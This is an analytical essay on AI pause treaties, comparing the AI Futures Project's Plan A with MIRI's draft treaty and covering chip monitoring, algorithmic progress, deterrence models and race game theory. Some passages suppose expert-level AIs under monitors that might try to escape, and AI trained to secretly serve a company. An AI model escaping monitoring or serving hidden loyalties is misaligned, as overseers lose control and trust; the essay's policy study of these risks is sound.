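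In the scenario, the two governments reach their deal in 2029, and large-scale AI research stops for about six months that year. They then take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them into data centres that each side may audit. In *Introducing Plan A*, Kokotajlo's team estimates that the governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 per cent hidden if one of them tried as hard as it could to cheat.

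If the world had 100 million H100-equivalents when the deal began (an invented figure), the missing 1.5 per cent would be 1.5 million, while the MIRI draft allows only 16 outside monitoring. Scher and colleagues warn that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Plan A relies instead on the proportion, because a hidden project would fall further behind as the legal projects kept adding chips.

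From the early 2030s the two governments set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. Today's AI companies keep building AI, but in monitored data centres, and people everywhere can use the results. In 2035 the governments stop raising the ceiling, with AI at about the level of the best human experts. Guards, human monitors and other AI systems watch these AIs, so that even one with bad intentions should be unable to escape. Vast numbers of the AIs work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are convinced that the AIs are trustworthy, they give them some final powers, such as control of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after.

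Plan A delays superintelligence by ten years, but the economy still changes quickly. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that in the scenario the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan's main purpose is to change how the transition to superintelligence happens, by spreading control among several countries and companies and leaving time to make the systems safe. *Introducing Plan A* argues that people should wait until 2100 if alignment takes that long, but the aim is still to build superintelligence safely, not to prevent it.

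To deter cheating, Plan A puts each country's data centres within the other's reach. American data centres are in Mongolia and need regular coded messages from China to keep running. Chinese ones are in Canada and need messages from the United States. If either side breaks the deal, the other can stop the messages and destroy the machines. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, questions whether a government would do this. China might tolerate an American violation because it would know that destroying American data centres meant losing its own. It would also be hard to win American support for building data centres in Mongolia, because President Trump has promised to penalise companies that build them abroad.

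The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A and calls it "plausible enough to aim for". The scenario assumes that the American government makes good decisions, and tries to predict realistically only how everyone else responds. Since publishing it, Kokotajlo, who leads the project, has changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, and he explained why to Lawfare.

### Should researchers publish or stop?

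The MIRI draft would stop dangerous research. Plan A would put nearly all of it on the internet.

Under the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, training and experiments would take place in special research data centres, and anyone could see the code, the methods and most of the results. Members of the public could buy time on the machines to run experiments on the newest models. The models' parameters and some of the data would stay secret. To make the parameters harder to steal, operators would limit the data leaving each centre to about one megabyte per second and publish all of it.

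Kokotajlo's team worries more about bad decisions by governments and companies than about secret projects, and it supports publication for two main reasons. First, if only the companies understand the newest systems, regulators have to ask the companies they regulate whether those systems are safe. Publication would let academics and rival companies find the mistakes. Second, publication would make it harder for a company or government to train an AI to serve it secretly, because outsiders could look through the training records.

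The team also expects publication to slow research down. Companies look for better algorithms because a secret one gives them an advantage. If every rival learned of a discovery at once, companies would have less reason to fund the research. This is plausible for commercial research, but academics already publish their discoveries and still compete hard to be first.

Secret projects can also read published research. The supplement gives rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak to them under three arrangements. With full publication, about 67 per cent would leak. If researchers worked inside a secure site but came and went and released edited reports, about 47 per cent would leak. If they lived on the site and could not communicate with anyone outside, the figure would be about 14 per cent. Kokotajlo's team says that it has no expertise in security and would welcome better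 estimates.

Even if these guesses are right, publication might not help a secret project more, because the project benefits from the amount of progress that leaks and publication might reduce total progress. If publication made discovery 30 per cent slower than at the secure site that people can leave, which seems possible, about the same amount would leak under both arrangements. To match the sealed site, publication would have to make discovery nearly 80 per cent slower than it would be there, which seems very unlikely. The case for publication over a sealed site therefore has to depend on publication leading to better decisions, rather than on it keeping methods from cheats.

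Under Plan A, two governments limit how fast companies may improve their algorithms, try to get most progress from additional chips, and can forbid the use of a published method that looks too dangerous. Some restriction of this kind is necessary because, at the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, ten years of unrestricted research would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 59,000, and counting chips would be of little use by 2040.

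The designs agree that research must slow down, but differ over what should happen to the ideas that people have anyway. The answer depends mostly on how much compute the next important ideas need. If they work only on enormous clusters, publishing them does little harm, because inspectors control the clusters. If someone discovers a method that produces dangerous AI on a few hundred chips, publication gives it to everyone, permanently. Scher and colleagues take the second possibility seriously and note that approaches other than today's might need far less compute. For a halt meant to last decades, restricting research looks like the safer choice because the restriction can be lifted if it proves unnecessary, although enforcing it would be difficult. Publication makes more sense in Plan A, where large projects continue and outsiders have something to scrutinise.

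Publication would also help China. Forethought considers this a serious drawback, since China would catch up on algorithms as well as chips and could win a race if the deal collapsed. The AI Futures Project considers much the same effect a benefit, because it stops any one company or country from pulling far ahead. Publication might also help persuade China to sign.

Outside auditing may be more realistic than full research transparency. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a staff member at the evaluation group METR, argues for full openness but describes auditing as the fallback. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in would see much less than the public would under Plan A, but they could start without a treaty.

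### Who decides what the evidence means?

People have to interpret the evidence this equipment produces. If a data centre uses 3 per cent more power than its declared work should need, someone has to decide whether the cause is a faulty meter or a secret training run. Officials may want to believe the harmless explanation, particularly if the alternative is a confrontation with a nuclear power.

Plan A's scenario includes a harder case, in which a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let an AI learn on the job from small amounts of data. Because the research is published, everyone finds out quickly. The method would be both very valuable and dangerous, and governments disagree about whether to forbid it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan gives governments no procedure for settling such a dispute short of destroying one another's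 data centres.

One of the plan's creators replied under the same essay that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better proposal. He argued that openness and the threat of destruction would be a significant improvement even if governments had to improvise everything else case by case. That is a fair argument for Plan A over no agreement, but it doesn't answer the objection that governments need to know how disputes will be settled before they place their data centres within a rival's reach.

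Publishing the data partly addresses the wider worry about officials' judgement. Officials will find it harder to explain away a warning if thousands of outsiders have seen the same data, though those outsiders still cannot make them act.

The MIRI draft has a process for resolving disputes, but its default rule is more useful. A medium-sized training run cannot begin until American and Chinese inspectors have both approved it, so it doesn't go ahead if they disagree. This suits a treaty meant to halt AI development. It would suit Plan A less well, because either government could block a rise in the ceiling to gain an advantage in an unrelated dispute, such as one over tariffs.

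### Longer shutdowns

The AI Futures Project also considered a longer shutdown, which it calls Plan S. Governments would ban AI research that needs large amounts of compute, much as the MIRI draft would, and would not let it resume after six months. Compliance would be simpler to check than under Plan A. According to the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, governments could enforce the ban through declarations and physical inspections, without giving anyone digital access to the computers. Because there would be no large experiments, nobody would have to decide whether a particular one was safe enough.

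Kokotajlo's team prefers Plan A mainly because it expects any such deal to break down eventually. Plan S is meant to delay AI longer than Plan A, and it might also change the order of the transition if people used the time to enhance human intelligence.

A still stronger proposal is to dismantle the production of advanced chips. Under the MIRI draft, the chips would remain, so a government that abandoned the treaty could start training almost at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed, giving others far longer to intervene. They chose the milder version to keep the benefits of existing AI. Dismantling the industry would be physically feasible because it depends on so few companies and machines, but some of the same production processes also make smartphone chips,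 so the damage would spread well beyond AI.

Dismantling would also make any hidden chips more valuable. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would be insignificant beside Plan A's huge legal projects, but in a world without other AI chips it might be the most powerful computer. Its owners could spend years improving their algorithms with nobody ahead of them. States would therefore have to search even harder for existing chips before destroying the industry that makes new ones.

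As a compromise, Forethought suggests stopping the building of AI chips and chip factories but letting capability rise slowly through better software. Under Plan A, the stock of compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so one that began in 2040 after the agreement broke down would run roughly 600 times faster than one in 2030. Without the extra chips, this acceleration would not happen. But software leaks more easily than hardware, and new kinds of software may be harder to supervise than larger versions of today's models, whose written reasoning people can still read. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards starting with software, because governments could add chips later much more easily than they could persuade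 anyone to destroy them.

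## How long could such an agreement hold?

A limit on AI weakens over time even while everyone obeys it. Factories keep making chips, so a country that decides to cheat has more computing power each year. Researchers also keep finding better methods, so each chip achieves more. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, combines the two as "effective compute", the amount of compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

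Suppose a secret project has one-hundredth of the compute it needs. If its stock of chips doubles every six months and algorithms improve threefold a year, its effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and it has enough after about 22 months. If inspectors stop it from getting any new chips, reaching that level from better algorithms alone takes a little over four years. Limiting chip production therefore delays the project, but the length of the delay depends on how fast algorithms improve.

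### How fast do algorithms improve?

The best-known estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made this estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* by studying hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They started with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's errors from its size and the amount of text it trains on. They then allowed each unit of size and text to become more effective every year, and calculated how fast that effectiveness had to grow to match the models' actual results. MIRI's draft treaty relies on a figure of the same size.

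Ho also led a later study that arrived at about sixfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that

$$C = k \log F + b$$

where *C* is capability, *F* is training compute, *k* is the benefit of adding compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared smaller and larger versions of Meta's Llama models, which share a training recipe within each generation and differ mainly in compute. Three generations gave an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6. The average hides a lot of disagreement. One generation of Llama implied fourfold progress and another twentyfold, and the full range runs from 1, which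 would mean no progress at all, to 50.

Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, later estimated how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports that it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. For each of a dozen levels of capability, Scher drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median line gave a factor of 16, and an average weighted toward the levels he trusted most gave about 60. Individual levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000, which suggests that the method is fragile. Scher's forecast for the following year was 20, with a likely range of 2 to 200.

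A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought these numbers were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and newer models use more compute to answer each question. But the critic still expected catching up to be fast, predicting that within a year someone would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a leading Chinese model, with about a thirteenth of the training compute.

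The MIRI draft's two thresholds are 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, so a capability that needs a prohibited run today becomes available to anyone once its compute requirement falls 100-fold.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 4.2 years |
| Combined benchmarks | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 2.6 years |
| Catch-up, median | 16 times | 1.7 years |
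| Catch-up, weighted average | 60 times | 1.1 years |

Governments could respond by tightening the limits, but they could not keep doing so for long. To keep the same capability out of reach, they would have to cut the draft's allowance of 16 unmonitored chips to one after about two and a half years at the threefold rate, or 18 months at the sixfold rate.

The faster rates cannot continue for long. After ten years at 6 times a year, those 16 chips could match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about one second, which is implausible for any method that learns from large amounts of text. The estimates are therefore more reliable for the first few years of a pause than for its second decade.

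### Would progress be this fast during a pause?

Researchers measured all these rates while developers were buying more compute every year, so the extra compute may account for part of them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by training small language models with old and new methods. Most of the individual improvements they tested saved less than half the compute. Together, all the improvements, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, made training only about 8 times more efficient at small scale.

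But the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was about 8-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the larger training runs of 2023 and got 352-fold. They found one other improvement that mattered more at larger scale, a 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training text, which added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain they could reconstruct.

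Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) how the usual method of measuring algorithmic progress can mislead. If a developer had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only trained larger ones, the method would show algorithms improving every year, even though nobody had discovered anything new. A treaty that froze the size of training runs would immediately stop this apparent progress.

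Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and its correct sizing, improvements to the core learning methods have produced less than a tenfold saving since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, a 100-fold saving would take more than 17 years. His estimate excludes better training data, which has helped a great deal. He checks it against nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's 2019 model, GPT-2. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, and nanochat costs $73. Byrnes attributes roughly a sixfold saving to cheaper hardware, which leaves about 100-fold for better algorithms, data and engineering over seven years, or slightly less than twofold a year. His breakdown of the savings is a guess, but the total comes from a model that people can train themselves.

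A freeze would also make new methods harder to discover. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow discovery as well as use, because some ideas look unimpressive in small experiments and show their value only in large ones. A commenter under *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* goes further, arguing that most past innovations would never have happened if compute had not become cheaper, because researchers found them by trial and error, which would have been too expensive.

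The catch-up rates are the least suitable figures for judging how long a pause could hold. Catching up is quick partly because developers can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using existing models, so distillation would continue for abilities that AI already has. But the treaty is mainly meant to prevent abilities that no model has yet, and developers would have no model to copy those from.

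There are also reasons to expect faster progress. Epoch AI considers it plausible that most of the measured gain came from better data, and points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. A pause that left companies free to improve their data might not slow that progress much. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues were also very small. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, so applying their results to the training runs of 2023 means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. The experiments did not test the effects of data or of the training that turns a raw language model into a reasoning system.

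If a pause restricts training runs but not research, a reasonable guess seems to be that better algorithms would cut the computing power needed for a given AI capability by a factor of 2 to 3 each year. A 100-fold safety margin in computing power would then last between four and seven years. Effective restrictions on research would lengthen that period, and AI systems that can do the research would shorten it.

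### A method that needs few chips

If Byrnes is right about how AI will develop, these rates will not matter. He expects today's language models to give way to a different kind of AI that would not depend on huge collections of human writing and would need very little compute to go from a blank state to human-level intelligence. He thinks researchers who experiment with toy models and publish what they learn are the most likely to find it, and that once the method was public, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch. Inspections of large data centres would not detect this training.

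Byrnes draws some support from the history of language models. Within a few years of the transformer's arrival, researchers seem to have come close to the best efficiency it allowed. A new method that needed little compute would be cheap to experiment with, so if researchers improved it as quickly, the time between its discovery and a dangerous system could be short. Byrnes admits that he has no experience training language models and may be misreading their history.

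People who favour compute limits reply that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress has depended on scale, a figure that appears to come from the 88 per cent Gundlach and colleagues calculated. This is good evidence that AI of the present kind needs a lot of compute, but it doesn't rebut Byrnes, who relies on the same study. He agrees that the gains of the past decade came mostly from one architecture and its use at scale. But he claims that the next architecture will be different, and a study of old methods can't show whether he is right.

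The reply is also weak because Gundlach and colleagues found slow progress at very small scales, perhaps only 20-fold over a decade for training runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, while the MIRI draft would let anyone train with up to a million times more compute. The draft's lower threshold is close to the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the transformer's 352-fold advantage, so developers could show the value of a new method like the transformer in a run that needs nobody's permission. Scale dependence would protect the world from such a method only if the limit were far lower than anyone has proposed.

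Methods of building powerful AI with little computing power are probably hard to find. Researchers have had small computers and strong incentives for decades, and Epoch AI asks why nobody has found such methods already if they are easy to find. This makes an imminent discovery less likely, but a long agreement has to last through many years of searching. If the chance of a discovery were 3 per cent a year (an invented figure), it would be 26 per cent over ten years and 60 per cent over thirty. This cumulative risk strengthens the case for restricting research in a treaty meant to last decades.

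### Gan's clock

A government may also simply break the agreement. How long the others have to respond is the subject of a model by the economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*. It has two countries, a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The leader's capability *F* grows according to

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

Capability runs from 0, when AI can do the engineering work of machine learning, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. *K* is the leader's stock of compute, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share it spends on making AI more capable. *φ* is how much AI helps with AI research, and it rises tenfold as capability goes from 0 to 1. Gan sets *ε* at one half, so quadrupling the compute spent on research doubles the pace.

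The follower's capability $F_B$ grows in two ways:

$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = a_B e^{\gamma t}\,\frac{\phi(F_B)}{\phi(0)} + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

The part of the equation before the plus sign represents the follower's own research, which speeds up as its compute grows and its AI improves. The part after it represents diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Each month diffusion closes a fixed share *δ*, about 10.6 per cent, of the remaining gap, and it stops if the follower catches up. At the start, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

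If the leader halts, diffusion therefore fades as the follower approaches, and the last stretch takes longest. When the follower's own research runs at a constant speed *a* and the initial gap is *G*, the time it needs to catch up is

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

In Gan's full version, where research accelerates, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

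Now suppose both countries pause and one of them later cheats. The response window is the time a state has to act on a rival's breakout before it becomes decisive. For a breakout by the follower on day *d* of the pause, Gan defines it as

$$w(d) = T_{\text{catch}}(d) - \ell$$

where $T_{\text{catch}}(d)$ is the time the follower would need to catch up and *ℓ* is the time the leader needs to restart its own program. The gap in capability stays the same throughout an honest pause, but both countries keep adding chips, so a follower that cheats later moves faster. If the leader can restart immediately, the window is 12 months at the beginning, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years.

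A shorter window requires more monitoring. If monitors would make *m* discoveries a month on average, they catch a cheat within the window with probability $1 - e^{-mw}$. A country that cheats and escapes gets a payoff *U*. If its rival catches it, the two countries race, and it gets *R*. Keeping the agreement pays *C*, which is less than *U* but more than *R*. Each country also pays *η* for every unit of monitoring. Cooperation can last only if some level of monitoring satisfies

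$$\frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{U-R}{C-R} \;\le\; m \;\le\; \frac{C-R}{\eta}$$

for both countries. Below the lower bound cheating is a good bet, and above the upper bound monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Gan sets *U* at 3.2, *C* at 2.5, *R* at 1 and *η* at 27, which makes the shortest tolerable window 6.9 months. In a planned 36-month pause, the follower's window shrinks to that length at month 18.9.

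| Case | Last month in which cooperation can be sustained |
|---|---|
| Base case | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Equal rivals, if a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Follower six months behind but with equal compute and no diffusion | Never |

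Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation less dangerous and therefore more valuable. In Gan's model, it reduces the chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 per cent, so each country has more to lose by cheating. With monitoring at half the cost, the model stops applying at month 31.8 because the pause would end before a cheating country could catch up, so that date does not mark a failure of deterrence.

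These dates follow from assumed scenario values and are not forecasts. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The payoffs depend on the values placed on survival and control, and Gan writes that no evidence guides those values. The results are sensitive to such choices. When Gan uses the higher risks of catastrophe from his own simulation instead of the assumed ones, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the threat to resume it is not credible.

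Deterrence in this model is also weaker than most governments would want. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout would go undetected until too late about 68 per cent of the time. The remaining risk of discovery makes cheating unattractive on average, but a government that believed its survival was at stake would probably want a higher chance of detecting a breakout in time.

It is also unclear whether being overtaken temporarily would be decisive. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower pulls ahead. But it then has nobody to learn from, and the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. How soon the follower overtakes the leader matters only if a temporary lead is worth having, for example because a country could use it to disable its rival's program.

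The window shrinks because compute keeps growing during the pause. This may be the most useful result, because it doesn't depend on the payoffs. If the treaty also stopped the growth of compute, the window in Gan's equations would no longer shrink, and it would be roughly 15 months long from the start instead of 12. This favours the MIRI draft's option of capping chip production over Plan A, which adds chips throughout. Even with a cap, secret improvements in algorithms would shorten the window in the same way as extra chips.

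### Restraint by one country

In Gan's model, a leader with a six-month lead can pause alone for up to 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If it does safety research during that time, the simulated chance of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 per cent. A joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27 per cent, but a joint pause can continue beyond 12 months.

Both results assume that the danger ends when one country reaches the top of the scale, perhaps because it can then protect everyone. If the follower's program stays dangerous until it also reaches the top, a halt by the leader alone lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99 to 94 per cent.

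Some domestic rules make matters worse in the model. A monthly ceiling on risk makes the leader's own program safer, but it raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent. The ceiling slows the leader most when its AI is already very capable, which gives a less careful follower time to catch up. Spreading the delay evenly works better, provided that the leader keeps at least 0.85 per cent of its compute on capability research. With less, it may lose its lead. These percentages, like the dates, depend on the model's assumptions, but slowing down late does seem dangerous if the follower doesn't slow down as well.

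### How long have nuclear agreements lasted?

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It took effect in February 2011, and the two governments extended it once, in 2021, for the maximum five years. It expired on 5 February 2026, after 15 years. On-site inspections lasted only about nine years, because they stopped in March 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, although it said it would respect the limits.

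The Iran nuclear deal was shorter-lived. Iran agreed in July 2015 to limit its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, and the deal took effect in January 2016. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in mid-2019, so the main restrictions held for about three and a half years.

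Governments abandoned both agreements openly, over wider disputes or after a change of leadership, and not because inspectors had missed a secret breakout. Gan's clock covers only the temptation to cheat, and on this evidence an AI agreement might well fail for another reason while its monitoring still worked. Two agreements are a small sample, but they show that a treaty between rivals can last much longer than 19 months, and that good compliance doesn't guarantee it will.

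The Iran deal is the closer parallel to AI because its designers also worked with a response window. They wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months, so that other countries would have time to react. Barack Obama acknowledged in 2015 that this window might shrink almost to zero after about 13 years, as Iran installed better centrifuges. Once Iran began to exceed the limits, it enriched uranium to a higher level than it had before the deal, and within a few years American officials estimated that it could produce enough material for a bomb in weeks. Its engineers had kept their knowledge and added to it, much as AI researchers would during a pause.

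New START's limit of 1,550 warheads meant roughly the same thing in 2026 as in 2011, because a warhead was still about as destructive. A limit on training compute would be harder to maintain, because better algorithms would let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. If an AI treaty lasted 15 years and algorithms improved only twofold a year, its thresholds would have to fall more than 30,000-fold to keep out the same capabilities, and Washington and Beijing would have to agree to each reduction.

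## Does economic and military competition rule restraint out?

Washington and Beijing will negotiate over thresholds only if they believe they can hold back without serious harm to themselves, and according to a common argument they can't. A company that delays a model loses customers to its rivals, along with the revenue that would have paid for its next model. A state that delays may face an enemy with far stronger AI. Restraint therefore gives an advantage to the least restrained competitor, and because everyone can see this, nobody holds back.

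Governments have dealt with this problem before among companies in one country. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined the same safety institute, as the historian Niall Ferguson notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). A company loses much less by being cautious if the same rule binds all its competitors. Competition between the United States and China is harder to restrain because no government has authority over both.

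### The stakes in 2026

Four American technology companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). In September, Axios put OpenAI's annual rate at almost $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). Both revenue figures come from unnamed sources.

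Ferguson considers what happens if Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. A 10 per cent return on $9 trillion would be $900 billion of profit a year, which by his reckoning would require $2.7 trillion of revenue, about 20 times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison is rough, because cloud companies also earn money from AI, but it shows how much growth investors are counting on and why they would resist a pause. But if they lost patience, the race might slow without any agreement.

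The American government wants to win the international competition in AI. In March 2026 the White House told Congress that state laws should not obstruct a national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance". In May President Trump postponed an order creating a voluntary review of new models, saying that America was leading and he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that". He signed a weaker version on 2 June. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over."

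Chinese officials talk more about security and cooperation. Ferguson cites an article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, that calls for more work on preventing risks from frontier technologies and for special protection of strategic assets. In June China's top diplomat said that Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation, according to a CNBC report cited by Semafor. These statements don't establish that China would accept a limit on its own systems or that it is determined to race whatever the consequences.

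In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) denied that a true race had begun. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of thinking.) They pointed out that governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries and many companies published their models. This evidence predates the 2026 surge in spending, so it is weaker now, but their warning that a country can start a race by insisting that one is inevitable still applies.

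### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

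Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher *μ* means more safety, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

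The results change if teams know their own capability, or everyone's. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to four cases.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
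| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team then can't tell whether cutting corners would help. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take risks, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever a rival is close behind.

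In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state *i* beats state *j* with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}}$$

where *e* is now the usual mathematical constant and *m* is how decisive a small lead is. When *m* is low, states have little to gain from cutting corners and the race is fairly safe. In one simulation with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge until *m* reached about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. Above that, secrecy was safer.

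Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they didn't have, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961 America had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four, and by 1965 America had over 1,000. Knowing a rival's progress can also be dangerous. Washington learned from the launch of Sputnik that its rival was slightly ahead, and the United States rushed its own satellite into orbit about four months later.

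AI may now be in the more dangerous position. Benchmark scores are public, American and Chinese models are fairly close in capability, and developers have a good idea of how much additional compute will improve their models, all of which probably makes the race more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that risk rises if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, and a losing AI company's tests presumably could. But in both models everyone is already racing and chooses only how careful to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information may play a different role where agreements are possible, because a state can then restrain itself on condition that its rival does the same.

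### When does racing pay?

Suppose two states can each race or hold back, with these invented payoffs. If both make the same choice, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. But any race, whether by one state or both, ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, and then both get 0. The table shows one state's average payoff.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
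| *p* = 0.2: hold back | 5 | 1.6 |
| *p* = 0.2: race | 8 | 4 |
| *p* = 0.7: hold back | 5 | 0.6 |
| *p* = 0.7: race | 3 | 1.5 |

When catastrophe is 20 per cent likely, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 4 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 5 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When catastrophe is 70 per cent likely, a state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a state that expects its rival to race gets 1.5 by racing and only 0.6 by holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at *p* = 0.5, where racing alone is worth 10 × 0.5 = 5, the same as mutual restraint.

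When *p* is above 0.5, restraint depends on trust. If *p* is 0.6, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 55 per cent likely to do the same. If *p* is 0.8, 17 per cent is enough. Verification is therefore most valuable when the danger is barely high enough to make restraint attractive. When *p* is below 0.5, verification cannot secure restraint unless the states also punish cheating. At *p* = 0.2, the punishment would have to reduce a lone racer's payoff by more than 3.

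Whether governments race depends on how likely they believe a race is to kill everyone, and one optimistic government is enough to start one. If American leaders put the risk at 20 per cent and Chinese leaders put it at 70 per cent, America races, and China then races too, even though it would have kept an agreement.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point. It argues that people who expect a country to defy a ban imagine leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of great power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence built with anything like present knowledge would mean near-certain death, so no leader who understood this would build it. That follows if they are right about the risk, but many experts think the risk is much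 lower, and Bessent evidently worries more about losing. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a ban might need military enforcement against an unconvinced government.

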